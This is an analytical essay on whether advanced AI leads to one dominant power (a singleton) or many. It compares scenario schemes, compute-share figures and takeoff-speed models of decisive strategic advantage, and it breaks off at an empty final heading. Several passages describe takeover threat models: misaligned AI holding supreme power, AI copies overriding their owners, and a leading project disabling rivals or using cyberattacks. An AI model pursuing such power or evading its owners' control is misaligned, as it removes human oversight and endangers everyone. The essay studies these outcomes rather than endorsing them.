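# One Power or Many After Advanced AI: Singletons, Multipolar Worlds and the Case for Sorting Futures by Polarity

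## The contrast between one power and many, and the schemes built on it

Polarity is the number of independent centres of top-level power in a world. The term comes from the study of international relations, where the centres are states. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence use it for a more speculative question, which is whether a single agency would end up above everyone else if machines came to outdo the best human minds, or whether two or more powers would persist, none able to overrule the rest. A world under one such agency is a singleton, and a world of several powers is a multipolar outcome. Many schemes for sorting the futures that might follow advanced AI begin with this contrast, but some count states while others count AI systems or the organisations that build them, so two schemes can use "multipolar" for quite different worlds.

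### Polarity among states

A bipolar system has two great powers, such as the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. A multipolar system has three or more. The usual example is nineteenth-century Europe, whose great powers met regularly after the Napoleonic Wars to manage the continent's affairs. In a unipolar system, one state has so much more power than the others that they cannot counterbalance it.

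Unipolarity has few precedents. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth's *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* describes the American position after the Cold War as unknown in the modern era, and says the Soviet collapse left one superpower further ahead than before instead of restoring multipolarity. Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* reports that around 2011 the American budget for military research and development alone equalled 80 percent of China's entire defence spending. It also notes that scholars had thought little about a unipolar world before one emerged, which is a reason for caution about forecasting polarity decades ahead.

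Scholars broadly agree that polarity refers to the number of great powers, but they disagree about what makes a power great. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* sorts the definitions into three families, including one that compares states across many kinds of resources and another based on military power. Partly because their definitions differ, scholars variously describe today's world as unipolar, bipolar and multipolar. They also disagree about which arrangement is the most peaceful. Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer argued for bipolarity, William Wohlforth for unipolarity, and Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer for multipolarity, while Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found only a weak statistical link between polarity of any kind and war.

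For the AI debate, the most important feature of unipolarity is how much independence it leaves everyone else. *Unipolarity* (2012) explains that calling the world unipolar does not mean that the United States has set up a worldwide empire. Other governments still tax, legislate, arm themselves and refuse requests. Some AI writers nevertheless use "unipolar" for a world that one power controls completely, which is far more control than the United States has ever had. They also tend to use "multipolar" for every world with more than one centre of power. Scholars of international relations would call a world divided between Washington and Beijing bipolar, while most people who write about AI would call it multipolar.

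### From states to any top-level agency

The idea of a singleton drops the assumption that the powers at the top must be states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in informal remarks in 2002. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be one, and Bostrom also includes stranger cases, such as a moral code that enforces itself everywhere.

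Bostrom counts both a democratic world republic and an all-powerful machine as singletons because each could solve coordination problems on a global scale, for example by ending arms races that no participant can safely leave alone. An intelligent species with that ability may develop very differently from one without it. Bostrom allows that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. The same note contains the singleton hypothesis, the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, which Bostrom judged more likely true than not.

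The definition doesn't require AI, but Bostrom lists AI and molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) among the breakthroughs that could give a single agency a decisive lead. Later writers have mostly focused on AI, and their schemes rely on a handful of terms.

### The basic AI terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Definitions vary a little. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

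Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Its length affects polarity, because a rival six months behind is in a very different position if takeoff lasts a week than if it lasts ten years. People who expect a short takeoff usually have in mind an intelligence explosion, a runaway feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster.

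If the leader in that process gets far enough ahead, it may gain what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. The phrase recurs in most of the schemes below and often marks the border between one power and many. The holder might decline to use the advantage, so having it does not guarantee a singleton.

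An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its makers or humanity intend. Alignment determines who is really in charge. If a government builds a superintelligence that wins a decisive advantage, the power may belong to the government if the system is aligned, but belongs to the system if not. Alignment and polarity are therefore separate, and a scheme can combine them or leave one out.

An emulation, or "em", is a working software copy of a particular human brain. Engineers would make one by scanning the brain in enough detail and running the resulting model on a computer. In principle, they could do this without knowing how to design a mind from scratch. Because software is easy to copy, one successful emulation could become a very large population. It could also become a single ruler, since Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include a human mind moved to a computer and enhanced until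 it is superintelligent.

### Schemes centred on the machines

*Superintelligence* gave the contrast its familiar form. Bostrom discusses the singleton first and at length, and leaves multipolar scenarios to one later chapter. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of part of that chapter for an online reading group, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single agent takes over the world. Because this definition rules out only a takeover by one agent, it covers situations ranging from two wary governments to billions of competing software minds. Such a world might arise on its own, or people might aim for it because they think it is safer.

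To predict what a singleton will do, one needs to know its goals and abilities. With several powers, one must also know how they will interact, and for this Bostrom turns to economics. If machines can cheaply replace workers in a world with little regulation and secure property rights, wages should fall to about what the machines cost, and the owners of capital should collect the income. The reading-group summary cautions against taking Bostrom's brief treatment of such worlds as a sign of general agreement that a singleton is more likely or more important. The economist Robin Hanson, in particular, has long argued that many powers are more likely.

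Bostrom's pair left little room for the possibility that machines never become capable enough for anyone to take over. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, a translation of a Japanese paper from 2018, supplies that room by adding two scenarios:

- In the singleton scenario, an AI system goes on improving itself until it has a decisive strategic advantage. Takahashi tightens Bostrom's term to mean having an effective answer to every possible move by an opponent.
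- In the multipolar scenario, such an advantage is technically possible, but treaties or other outside pressures stop every agent short of it. A singleton could still form later if those pressures gave way.
- In the ecosystem scenario, improvement runs into a limit before any system can reach that level. Many AI agents depend on one another and on people, and nobody can switch the network off, much as nobody can now switch off the power grid. Takahashi takes this idea from the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa.
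- In the upper-bound scenario, machines that humans design never get past a sub-human level and cannot act without human instruction. This looked like a more open possibility in 2018 than it does now.

Takahashi separates the scenarios by which of six obstacles hold: limits on a machine's autonomy, on its ability to improve its own structure, on the energy efficiency of computing, on the speed at which it can renew its hardware, on the advantage it can gain over other agents, and on how far it can spread out in space and still react quickly. If machines cannot become autonomous, the result is the upper-bound scenario. A singleton requires one agent to overcome or get around all six obstacles.

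The energy obstacle looks weaker than some of the others. Takahashi starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. From this, Takahashi estimates that a simple arithmetic operation loses very roughly 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The paper also estimates that the human brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. That is about a thousand times the loss per arithmetic operation, so physics does not rule out a machine that matches the brain on the same power, although going far beyond human performance on conventional computers would take a lot of energy.

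The obstacle to gaining an advantage over others is more serious. Many prediction problems become so much harder as they grow that extra computing power brings only a small improvement. An agent slightly quicker than its rivals therefore gains little, and it would need orders of magnitude more computing power than any of them to be sure they could not outwit it. Takahashi allows, however, that an agent with a large accidental lead might make that lead permanent before the others catch up.

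Takahashi's multipolar and ecosystem scenarios are therefore more similar than their names suggest. An ecosystem can consist of superintelligences, and Takahashi points out that it then differs from the multipolar scenario only in whether a decisive strategic advantage remains possible. An observer who saw many powerful AI systems coexisting might not be able to tell which scenario it was.

Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026), drops the upper bound and crosses the other three scenarios with Aristotle's classification of governments. Aristotle sorted regimes by how many people rule and by whether they rule for the common good or for their own, which gives six forms. Inoue matches the singleton with rule by one, the multipolar scenario with rule by a few, and the ecosystem with rule by many. Each then has a good and a bad version:

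- An aligned singleton resembles a monarchy or a philosopher king, and a misaligned one a tyranny.
- Multipolar powers that cooperate form an aristocracy. If they compete without restraint they form an oligarchy, which Inoue thinks much more likely.
- A well-coordinated ecosystem corresponds to what Aristotle called a polity, a constitutional government by the many. If coordination fails, the ecosystem sinks into mob rule.

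The second axis changes meaning between scenarios. For a singleton, whether the outcome is good or bad depends on alignment, but in the other two scenarios it depends mainly on whether the powers coordinate. Even if every AI system obeyed its owner perfectly, the world could still become an oligarchy if the owners were at odds. Inoue is also not quite consistent about the singleton. The paper's definitions imply that it would disregard the welfare of others even if alignment succeeded, but the later classification includes an aligned singleton that rules for humanity's benefit. Inoue considers the ecosystem the most desirable and promising of the three scenarios because agents who need one another have reason to keep the system stable.

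A more recent vocabulary uses religious terms instead of political ones. "AI monotheism" is the expectation that one AGI will control everything, and "AI polytheism" is the expectation that many AIs of roughly equal power will coexist, in a fairly stable balance or at least for a long time. Polytheism ranges from an oligopoly of a few AIs to a very large population, and the practical difference between three powers and three billion may be as large as that between one and three. Game theory can describe the moves and countermoves of a few AIs, but economics and evolutionary theory are better suited to very large populations.

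### Schemes centred on states

Other schemes focus on governments and treat AI as what upsets the balance between them. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, starts from a period in which military power shifts between nations too quickly for the situation to last. It gives three possible outcomes. The outcome is unipolar if one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future. It is multipolar if no nation has such an advantage and none gains one before the end of the century. The third outcome is existential catastrophe, in which humanity is dead or has permanently lost power.

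The essay attaches rough odds to these outcomes. The leading AI project tries for supremacy with a probability of two thirds and for a shared arrangement with a probability of one third. A bid for supremacy avoids catastrophe one time in four, because the rush leaves little room for safety work, whereas the shared route avoids it three times in four. Multiplying gives:

- unipolar: 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 17 percent
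- multipolar: 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25 percent
- catastrophe: the remaining 7/12, or about 58 percent

On these numbers, failed bids for supremacy account for six sevenths of the catastrophes. The figures are one person's judgement, not based on data, but they make the reasoning easy to inspect. They also show why the essay separates the first two outcomes. A nation that wants supremacy needs secrecy and speed, while a shared arrangement needs inspections and trust.

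Some of the essay's stories don't clearly fit their categories. In one multipolar story, the nuclear powers pool their work and create a single superintelligence that serves all their governments, whose wishes then shape the rest of history. Under Bostrom's definition, that could well be a singleton. In another, a state wins a decisive advantage and then chooses to give its power away, even though the essay defines a multipolar outcome as one where nobody gains such an advantage. The catastrophe category includes both single powers and multiple ones. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that AI systems that had displaced humanity might be either, and it classes both cases as catastrophe.

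Pavel and colleagues apply the contrast earlier, to the development of AGI. They reviewed existing writing and interviewed 26 people from AI research and geopolitics, including former policymakers, then combined two axes to make eight scenarios. The centralization axis runs from development by one actor or a small coalition to development by many. The geopolitical outcome axis has four values: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because someone halts its development. They present the scenarios as high-impact possibilities rather than as the most likely ones.

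Where several actors race closely, the four outcomes are a leading coalition of democracies, a second Cold War with China, a "Wild Frontier" in which states on both sides lose power, and a "Corked Bottle" in which development stops. Where one actor leads, the four outcomes are a return to the American primacy of the 1990s, Chinese dominance, an "AGI Coup" that weakens both the United States and its adversaries, and a war that halts development. Pavel and colleagues also considered an outcome in which the United States and its rivals gain equally on the rest of the world, but they included it in the first two columns because they expected one side usually to gain more.

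Centralization in this sense describes who develops AGI, which can be quite different from polarity, the distribution of power afterwards. In the coalition scenario, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, yet the United States still leads because it adopts the technology quickly and works with allies to keep advanced chips from its rivals. Even the scenarios with a single leader need not produce a singleton. The 1990s were unipolar in the ordinary sense, but other states were independent. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the two axes are not independent, because export controls can concentrate development, while cheaper training methods can spread it and make dominance harder to achieve.

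In *Advanced AI*, a study from the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) also use the concentration of development, but pair it with the speed of AI progress. They place five scenarios on these two axes and acknowledge that the dimensions are imprecise and the positions approximate. In their slow, decentralised scenario, progress levels off during 2026, which did not happen. In "Big AI", a few American companies come to dominate, and one of its two endings explores whether firms could control AI so completely that even governments could not challenge them, a possibility that a scheme counting only states would miss.

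The table sets the schemes side by side. Its last column shows whose number each one counts.

| Scheme | Categories | What separates them | Whose number it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2005 | Singleton, or no singleton | Whether one agency holds supreme power | Agencies of any kind |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Singleton; multipolar | Whether a single agent takes over the world | Agents of any kind |
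| Takahashi | Singleton; multipolar; ecosystem; upper bound | Which of six obstacles to machine ability and dominance hold | Mainly AI systems |
| Inoue | Singleton, multipolar and ecosystem, each in a good and a bad form | Number of rulers; whose benefit they serve | AI systems and the states or firms that own them |
| Monotheism and polytheism | One AI; many AIs, from a few to a vast population | Whether one AI controls everything | AI systems |
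| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | Unipolar; multipolar; existential catastrophe | Whether humanity keeps power, and whether one nation gains and uses a decisive advantage | Nations |
| Pavel and colleagues | Eight scenarios | Centralization of AGI development; which states gain or lose | Developers of AGI |
| Özcan and colleagues | Five scenarios | Speed of AI progress; concentration of development | Developers of advanced AI |

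## What counts as a single decision-making agency

Whether a future belongs under "one power" or "many" depends on what counts as one power, and writers on AI usually start from Bostrom's 2005 definition of a singleton. He borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. Under his definition, a singleton is a single agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

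### What the definition requires

Because the definition requires a single agency only at "the highest level", a singleton can contain many people, firms and local governments with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, as long as they cannot overrule the agency at the top or get away with defying it.

A singleton's domain has to include everyone close enough to affect it. On Bostrom's account, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were that close. Without this rule, any government that firmly controlled its own territory would count as a singleton.

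The power to prevent threats is harder to establish, because it can go unused for centuries. To know whether a government has it, one has to know what would happen in a serious rebellion, and nobody knows that in quiet times. Read strictly, the word "any" would also exclude every government in history, even if one of them had ruled the whole planet. Bostrom seems to mean something weaker, since the same note describes permanent stability only as a possibility. If a singleton could by definition defeat every threat that might ever arise, permanent stability would be guaranteed. The more natural reading is that it can defeat the threats that exist at the time.

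### Bostrom's own cases

A democratic world republic counts as a single decision-making agency if its central government can enforce the law in every province. Elections don't change this, because voters who remove a president leave the constitution and the courts in place, and the agency is the republic rather than its leader. A right to secede would be more of a problem, because if provinces could lawfully leave and arm themselves, the republic would be supreme only as long as they chose to stay.

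It can be unclear whether a world dictatorship counts as a single agency, because dictators depend on generals, police and bodyguards, any of whom might turn on them. If a coup only replaces one ruler with another, the regime survives and can still count as the agency. But if the generals split the army between them, the world suddenly has several powers, and it becomes doubtful whether the dictator could ever prevent internal threats.

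Bostrom also describes a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice because it would enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security. National governments could go on collecting taxes and arguing about borders. Whether this machine is a singleton depends on why it holds back, even though its behavior might be the same for a thousand years either way. If it could set taxes and move borders but chooses not to, it has effective control and qualifies. If its makers built it so that it can only stop wars, it is supreme in just that one field, so it does not qualify.

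Worldwide agreement on values stretches the word "agency" furthest. If every person or society, once advanced enough, ended up wanting essentially the same things, Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as a single agency. Nobody need give orders in such a world. People who want the same result can still disagree about how to reach it, and if what everyone values is their own survival, identical values would set them against each other. It is also unclear who would deal with a group whose values drifted away. Agreement on values could probably produce a singleton, but only if people also set up some way of making decisions and enforcing them, and that institution would then be the main reason the world was a singleton.

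A self-enforcing moral code is a stronger case because it includes a mechanism. Its followers are required to favour one another. Once enough people have joined, outsiders lose trade, protection and allies, so joining is in their interest, provided that followers can monitor one another and punish cheats. The code can then spread to everyone, and the same incentives keep dissenters compliant. Bostrom adds that the code must be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. A rule against murder would not be enough, even if everybody obeyed it, because it would leave taxation, territory and nearly everything else undecided.

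### Harder cases

The United States in the 1990s was far stronger than any other country but met no part of the definition. Russia had enough nuclear weapons to destroy American cities, and India and Pakistan tested their own in 1998 against American wishes. The US government could not tax the French or redraw China's borders.

Two superpowers with a treaty that neither can break may or may not count as a single agency, depending on what stops them from breaking it. If only fear of retaliation stops them, either side could still break the treaty by accepting retaliation, and no agency stands above them. If they have jointly built an enforcement system that neither can switch off and that would disable the weapons of whichever side cheated, that system can protect the treaty. But if the treaty covers only weapons, two separate governments still run everything else. They would come much closer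 to a singleton if they also had a binding procedure for settling new disputes.

One company's AI model might run in every ministry and army, under hundreds of different owners. This could count as one power or hundreds, depending on whether we count models or owners. We can decide by looking at what the copies do when their owners' orders conflict. If each copy fights for its owner, there are as many powers as before. If the copies refuse to fight and settle the matter among themselves, the model is the top decision-making agency, even if the owners believe otherwise. The company itself might be supreme if it could alter or shut down every copy remotely, even if it had never tried.

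Civil war makes it hard to say when a singleton has ended. There can be violence within a singleton, and a rebellion that the centre is certain to defeat does not threaten its supremacy. But if either side might win, there are now two powers. The singleton may have ended before the fighting began, when the rebels became strong enough to have a chance of winning, possibly without anyone noticing.

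### Three meanings of "polarity"

These cases are hard to sort partly because "polarity" conflates three things: the number of actors at the top, the concentration of resources among them, and the ability to solve global coordination problems. In a coordination problem, everyone would gain if all acted together, but each has a reason not to. According to Bostrom, every singleton can solve such problems.

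The number of great powers often doesn't match the distribution of wealth. In 1937 the United States had about 35 percent of world manufacturing and Japan only 3.5 percent, but scholars call the period multipolar, and Japan soon fought the United States for almost four years. In 1945 the American share of world output was larger than it has been in this century. Scholars still call the system that followed bipolar, because the Soviet Union had the military strength to block American aims.

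Coordination is only loosely related to either of the other two. Cold War rivals worked together to eradicate smallpox, and governments with no authority above them agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A world of many powers can solve some global problems, though perhaps not those where cheating brings the largest gains. A singleton might be able to solve these problems but not want to. For example, a world dictator could end an arms race between provinces, or let it continue because it kept them weak.

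### The effective number of powers

Of the three, concentration is the easiest to measure. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the powers' shares of some resource, written as fractions that add up to 1, the effective number of powers is:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Economists use the sum of squared shares to measure how concentrated a market is, and political scientists use its inverse to count the parties in a parliament. The sum is the chance that two units of the resource, picked at random, belong to the same power. Ten equal powers give an N of 10. With shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46, and N is about 2.2. The smallest power adds little to the sum because squaring shrinks small shares the most.

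Very different worlds can have nearly the same N. Two equal rivals give exactly 2, and a world where one power holds 71 percent and thousands of tiny ones share the rest gives very nearly 2, because 0.71 squared is about one half. The two rivals might hold each other in check, while the 71 percent power might be close to dominating everyone, so it is useful to give the largest share alongside N.

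The formula also leaves out the rules between the powers. It gives an N of 2 both for two equal powers on the brink of war and for two equal powers under a constitution that common courts and police can enforce, even though the second pair may form a singleton.

### Who holds AI computing power

Computing power, or "compute", is one of the few AI resources for which anyone publishes world shares. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a page from a research group that tracks the AI industry, puts 72 percent of the compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. N is about 1.8 if a single country holds the remaining 18 percent, and 1.9 if many countries hold a little each. The American share is also growing. A Taiwanese news report on the same research, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, puts the American share of new compute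 in the first half of 2026 at 78 percent, which gives an N of 1.5 to 1.6.

The effective number is close to 2 here because there is one very large holder of compute and several small ones, not because two rivals are well matched. On these figures, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China.

The result is different if one counts companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) measures each company's holdings as an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. At the end of 2025 Google had around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Together these five owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If no other owner is larger than Oracle, N is between 7 and 8.

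Many of the best-known AI developers are not on that list because they rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and get most of it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The same research estimates that five leading American developers together use about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the world's total. Among those five alone, N is 4.5. The ranges around the estimates are wide, and those for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been the larger user.

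| What is counted | Largest shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Compute by country, supplied since 2022 | United States 72%, China about 10% | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| New compute by country, first half of 2026 | United States 78% | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 | Google 25%, Microsoft 17%, Amazon 13%, Meta 11%, Oracle 5% | 7 to 8 |
| Compute used by five American developers, December 2025 | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16%, SpaceXAI 10% | 4.5 |

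All four rows cover much of the same hardware, so a writer can make the AI world look nearly unipolar or clearly multipolar by choosing what to count. The right choice depends on who could direct the chips in a crisis. The country figures are the better guide if the US government could take over American companies' data centres. Otherwise the company figures are better, although a company that rents its chips depends on whoever owns them.

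The same doubt applies to China. According to the notes to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, "China" in the ownership data is a single category for many companies and does not mean that the government owns their chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. The benefit of pooling would be limited, because Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, about a fifth of Google's holding. That figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by then, roughly a third of all the compute in China.

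The choice of unit matters too. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips, as 何 reports, but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. H100-equivalents are also imperfect, because they are based on each chip's maximum rated speed, and Epoch AI warns that real performance depends on the task.

Shares of compute also omit most of what makes a state or company hard to overrule, including soldiers, nuclear weapons, energy supplies, and the quality of the AI that runs on the chips. Russia, for example, barely appears in the compute figures, but no other country can give it orders.

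### Is the singleton hypothesis too easy to satisfy?

The singleton hypothesis is that "Earth-originating intelligent life will (eventually) form a singleton." Bostrom calls it an open question, and supports it partly with history. People have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and then international organisations, and extending this trend leads to a single order for the whole world. Better surveillance, lie detection and communication could help create a singleton, although wider use of cryptography could make centralised control harder. A catastrophe might also build support for one, since the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war.

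The historical evidence is weaker than it seems. Neither organisation could overrule a great power, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can each veto its decisions. The number of independent states has also risen sharply since 1945 as empires broke up. International organisations have multiplied over the same period, but states have transferred very little supreme authority to them.

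The wording makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a million years of rival powers would not count against it. The hypothesis also sets no minimum duration, so a singleton that collapsed after a week would be enough. "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes machines, and LessWrong's *Singleton*, an entry in the online forum's wiki, notes that a singleton need not support a civilisation and may destroy the existing one on coming to power. An AI that killed everybody and ran the planet alone would therefore confirm the hypothesis just as well as a democratic world republic would.

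A broad definition of a singleton also makes the singleton hypothesis more probable. Suppose there were four unrelated routes to a singleton, such as conquest, a negotiated world government, a runaway AI and a self-enforcing code, each with a 20 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent, so the hypothesis would be more likely true than not even though each route was unlikely to succeed. These numbers are illustrative, and real routes would affect one another.

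The singleton hypothesis leaves open what kind of agency takes power and when, but it requires that agency to be able to put down every threat on Earth and control taxation and territory everywhere, which no ruler or institution has ever been able to do. The hypothesis becomes too easy to satisfy mainly when a reader relaxes those requirements, for example by counting widespread agreement on values with no means of enforcing it. A peaceful world of two hundred like-minded states could then count as a singleton.

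Bostrom has good reason to group such different orders under one concept, since they can all solve global coordination problems. But the grouping makes for a vague forecast, because a republic and a tyranny could both end arms races and differ in almost everything else people care about. A more informative hypothesis would give a date and a minimum duration, and would name the body that makes decisions and how it enforces them. One testable version might be that by 2200 some institution will be able to overrule any government on Earth, and will keep that ability for at least a century.

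## Whether a lead in AI becomes lasting supremacy

The most discussed route to a singleton starts with one AI project pulling ahead of all the others. If it gets far enough ahead, it gains a decisive strategic advantage and could take over the world. The argument that this will end in lasting supremacy has four premises:

1. One project, company or country develops advanced AI before anyone else.
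2. Its lead is big enough from the start, or grows until it is.
3. It can turn better AI into power over everybody else.
4. It uses that power to keep rivals from catching up.

A leader could satisfy the first two and become rich without gaining lasting supremacy. Most of the disagreement is about the size of the lead, especially whether it would grow or shrink as progress sped up.

### Takeoff speed and the gap between projects

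In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares how long takeoff lasts with how far the second project lags behind the first. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it side by side, with none getting far ahead. If it lasts somewhere in between, either outcome is possible.

To estimate a typical lag, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The second country was 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles, and 60 with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. All of these lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. They average about 26 months, but three of the six are 4 months or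 less, so the average is a poor predictor of the lag in any one race. The country behind often had help from spies and published research.

Copying normally helps whoever is behind, but Bostrom gives reasons why it might help less with AI. A follower that falls too far back may no longer understand the leader's advances well enough to copy them. And if an AI system ran the leading project, there would be no unhappy employees for rivals to hire or bribe.

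Even a lead shorter than the takeoff might be decisive. Suppose takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its rival. Each project's AI takes nine months to reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point where the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and another three to reach superintelligence. The leader then reaches superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and a chance to disable the competing projects.

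### When a fixed lag becomes a growing gap

That example depends on progress speeding up towards the end. Bostrom models this by making the rate of improvement equal to the design effort going into a system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. In one illustration, people contribute a constant effort c, the system contributes effort equal to its own intelligence I, and improvement gets easier in proportion to I. This gives:

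dI/dt = (c + I) × I

Bostrom assumes that before the crossover, when nearly all the effort comes from people, the system doubles in ability every 18 months. After the crossover, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system becomes a thousand times as capable in just under 18 months.

If two projects follow the path given by this equation and stay three months apart, the leader is only 12 percent more capable than the follower until the leader reaches the crossover. A year after the leader's crossover, it is 59 percent more capable, and after 17 months it is about four times as capable. Three days before the 18-month mark, the ratio is about 33 to 1. At 18 months the equation gives infinite intelligence, so physical limits would have to slow the real process before then.

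The gap grows in this model because each gain in ability speeds up the next by more than a proportional amount. Suppose instead that the rate of improvement is proportional to I raised to some power p. What happens to the leader's advantage then depends on p:

| Value of p | Growth | Ratio of leader to follower at a fixed lag |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Faster than exponential | Keeps rising |
| Exactly 1 | Exponential | Stays the same |
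| Below 1 | Slower than exponential | Falls towards 1 |

If AI capability grows exponentially, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable as a rival, where L is the rival's lag and d is the time capability takes to double. With a six-month lag, the leader is twice as capable if d is six months and 64 times as capable if d is one month. Producing a singleton this way generally requires capability to double many times before rivals can catch up, which is a much stricter condition than being first.

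Doubling times may not be that short. Training a new model has commonly taken three to six months, so a project three months ahead might complete one extra round of improvement before its rival caught up. Language models also show diminishing returns, since each further reduction of the same size in prediction error requires several times more resources. Chips and power stations take months or years to build, however capable the designer is. But an AI system might escape some of these limits if it could learn new skills without a full retraining, or improve the software around the model instead of the model itself.

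The leader would also have to turn its better AI into power before its rivals finished their own takeoff. If they are only a few months behind, slow methods such as winning elections or buying up industries would probably take too long. Faster methods, such as cyberattacks, might work in time, but their success would depend on how quickly defenders can respond.

### The argument that a slow takeoff is enough

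Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could get far enough ahead to dominate even if takeoff lasted years. He started from a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this to mean that progress would spread across many projects and none would dominate.

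Kokotajlo first asked how far ahead a country in the industrial era would have needed to be to take over the world. He used Elo ratings from chess, where a 400-point difference gives the stronger player about a 90 percent chance of winning. By his rough estimate, Germany in 1939 would have outranked the whole world of 1910 by about 400 points. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could easily beat those built 30 years earlier. He concluded that a 30-year lead would have been enough, but no great power ever got that far ahead of the others. If progress is 10 times faster, a 3-year lead should be enough, and if it is 100 times faster, a lead of about three and a half months should be.

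The comparison overstates Germany's advantage, because its tanks and aircraft needed fuel and spare parts that the world of 1910 would have struggled to supply. Better technology also doesn't always bring control. The United States had far better weapons than the Taliban for twenty years, but the Taliban still took over Afghanistan in 2021.

Next, Kokotajlo explained how a project could build up such a lead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. In his model, every project can use all public discoveries plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private discoveries has the most to work with. If having more ideas helps a project find new ones, the leading project's private store also grows fastest.

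A leader in AI can turn its lead into lasting supremacy only if it can keep its secrets and go without the money it would make by selling them. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would still work at their usual pace. Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still took four more years to build a bomb. As for money, he pointed out that the AI company DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy was much leakier than one AI project. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that, in the future Christiano described, a single project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not it chose to use that advantage.

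Part of the arithmetic in Kokotajlo's example is wrong. The leader's one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he says is like a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. It reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused being ahead in ideas with being ahead in time. Suppose the world finds 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 300 private ones, which puts it three years ahead. If AI then makes everyone ten times as productive, rivals can find 300 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 private ideas.

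A lead in time shrinks as general progress speeds up, unless the leader is responsible for much of that progress. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, everyone else gets those ideas too. Kokotajlo withdrew his original argument, though he still believed that a 30-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era. He also thought that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it was doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Whether a lead becomes decisive would then depend on how concentrated AI research is.

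### Why small leaders usually lose their lead

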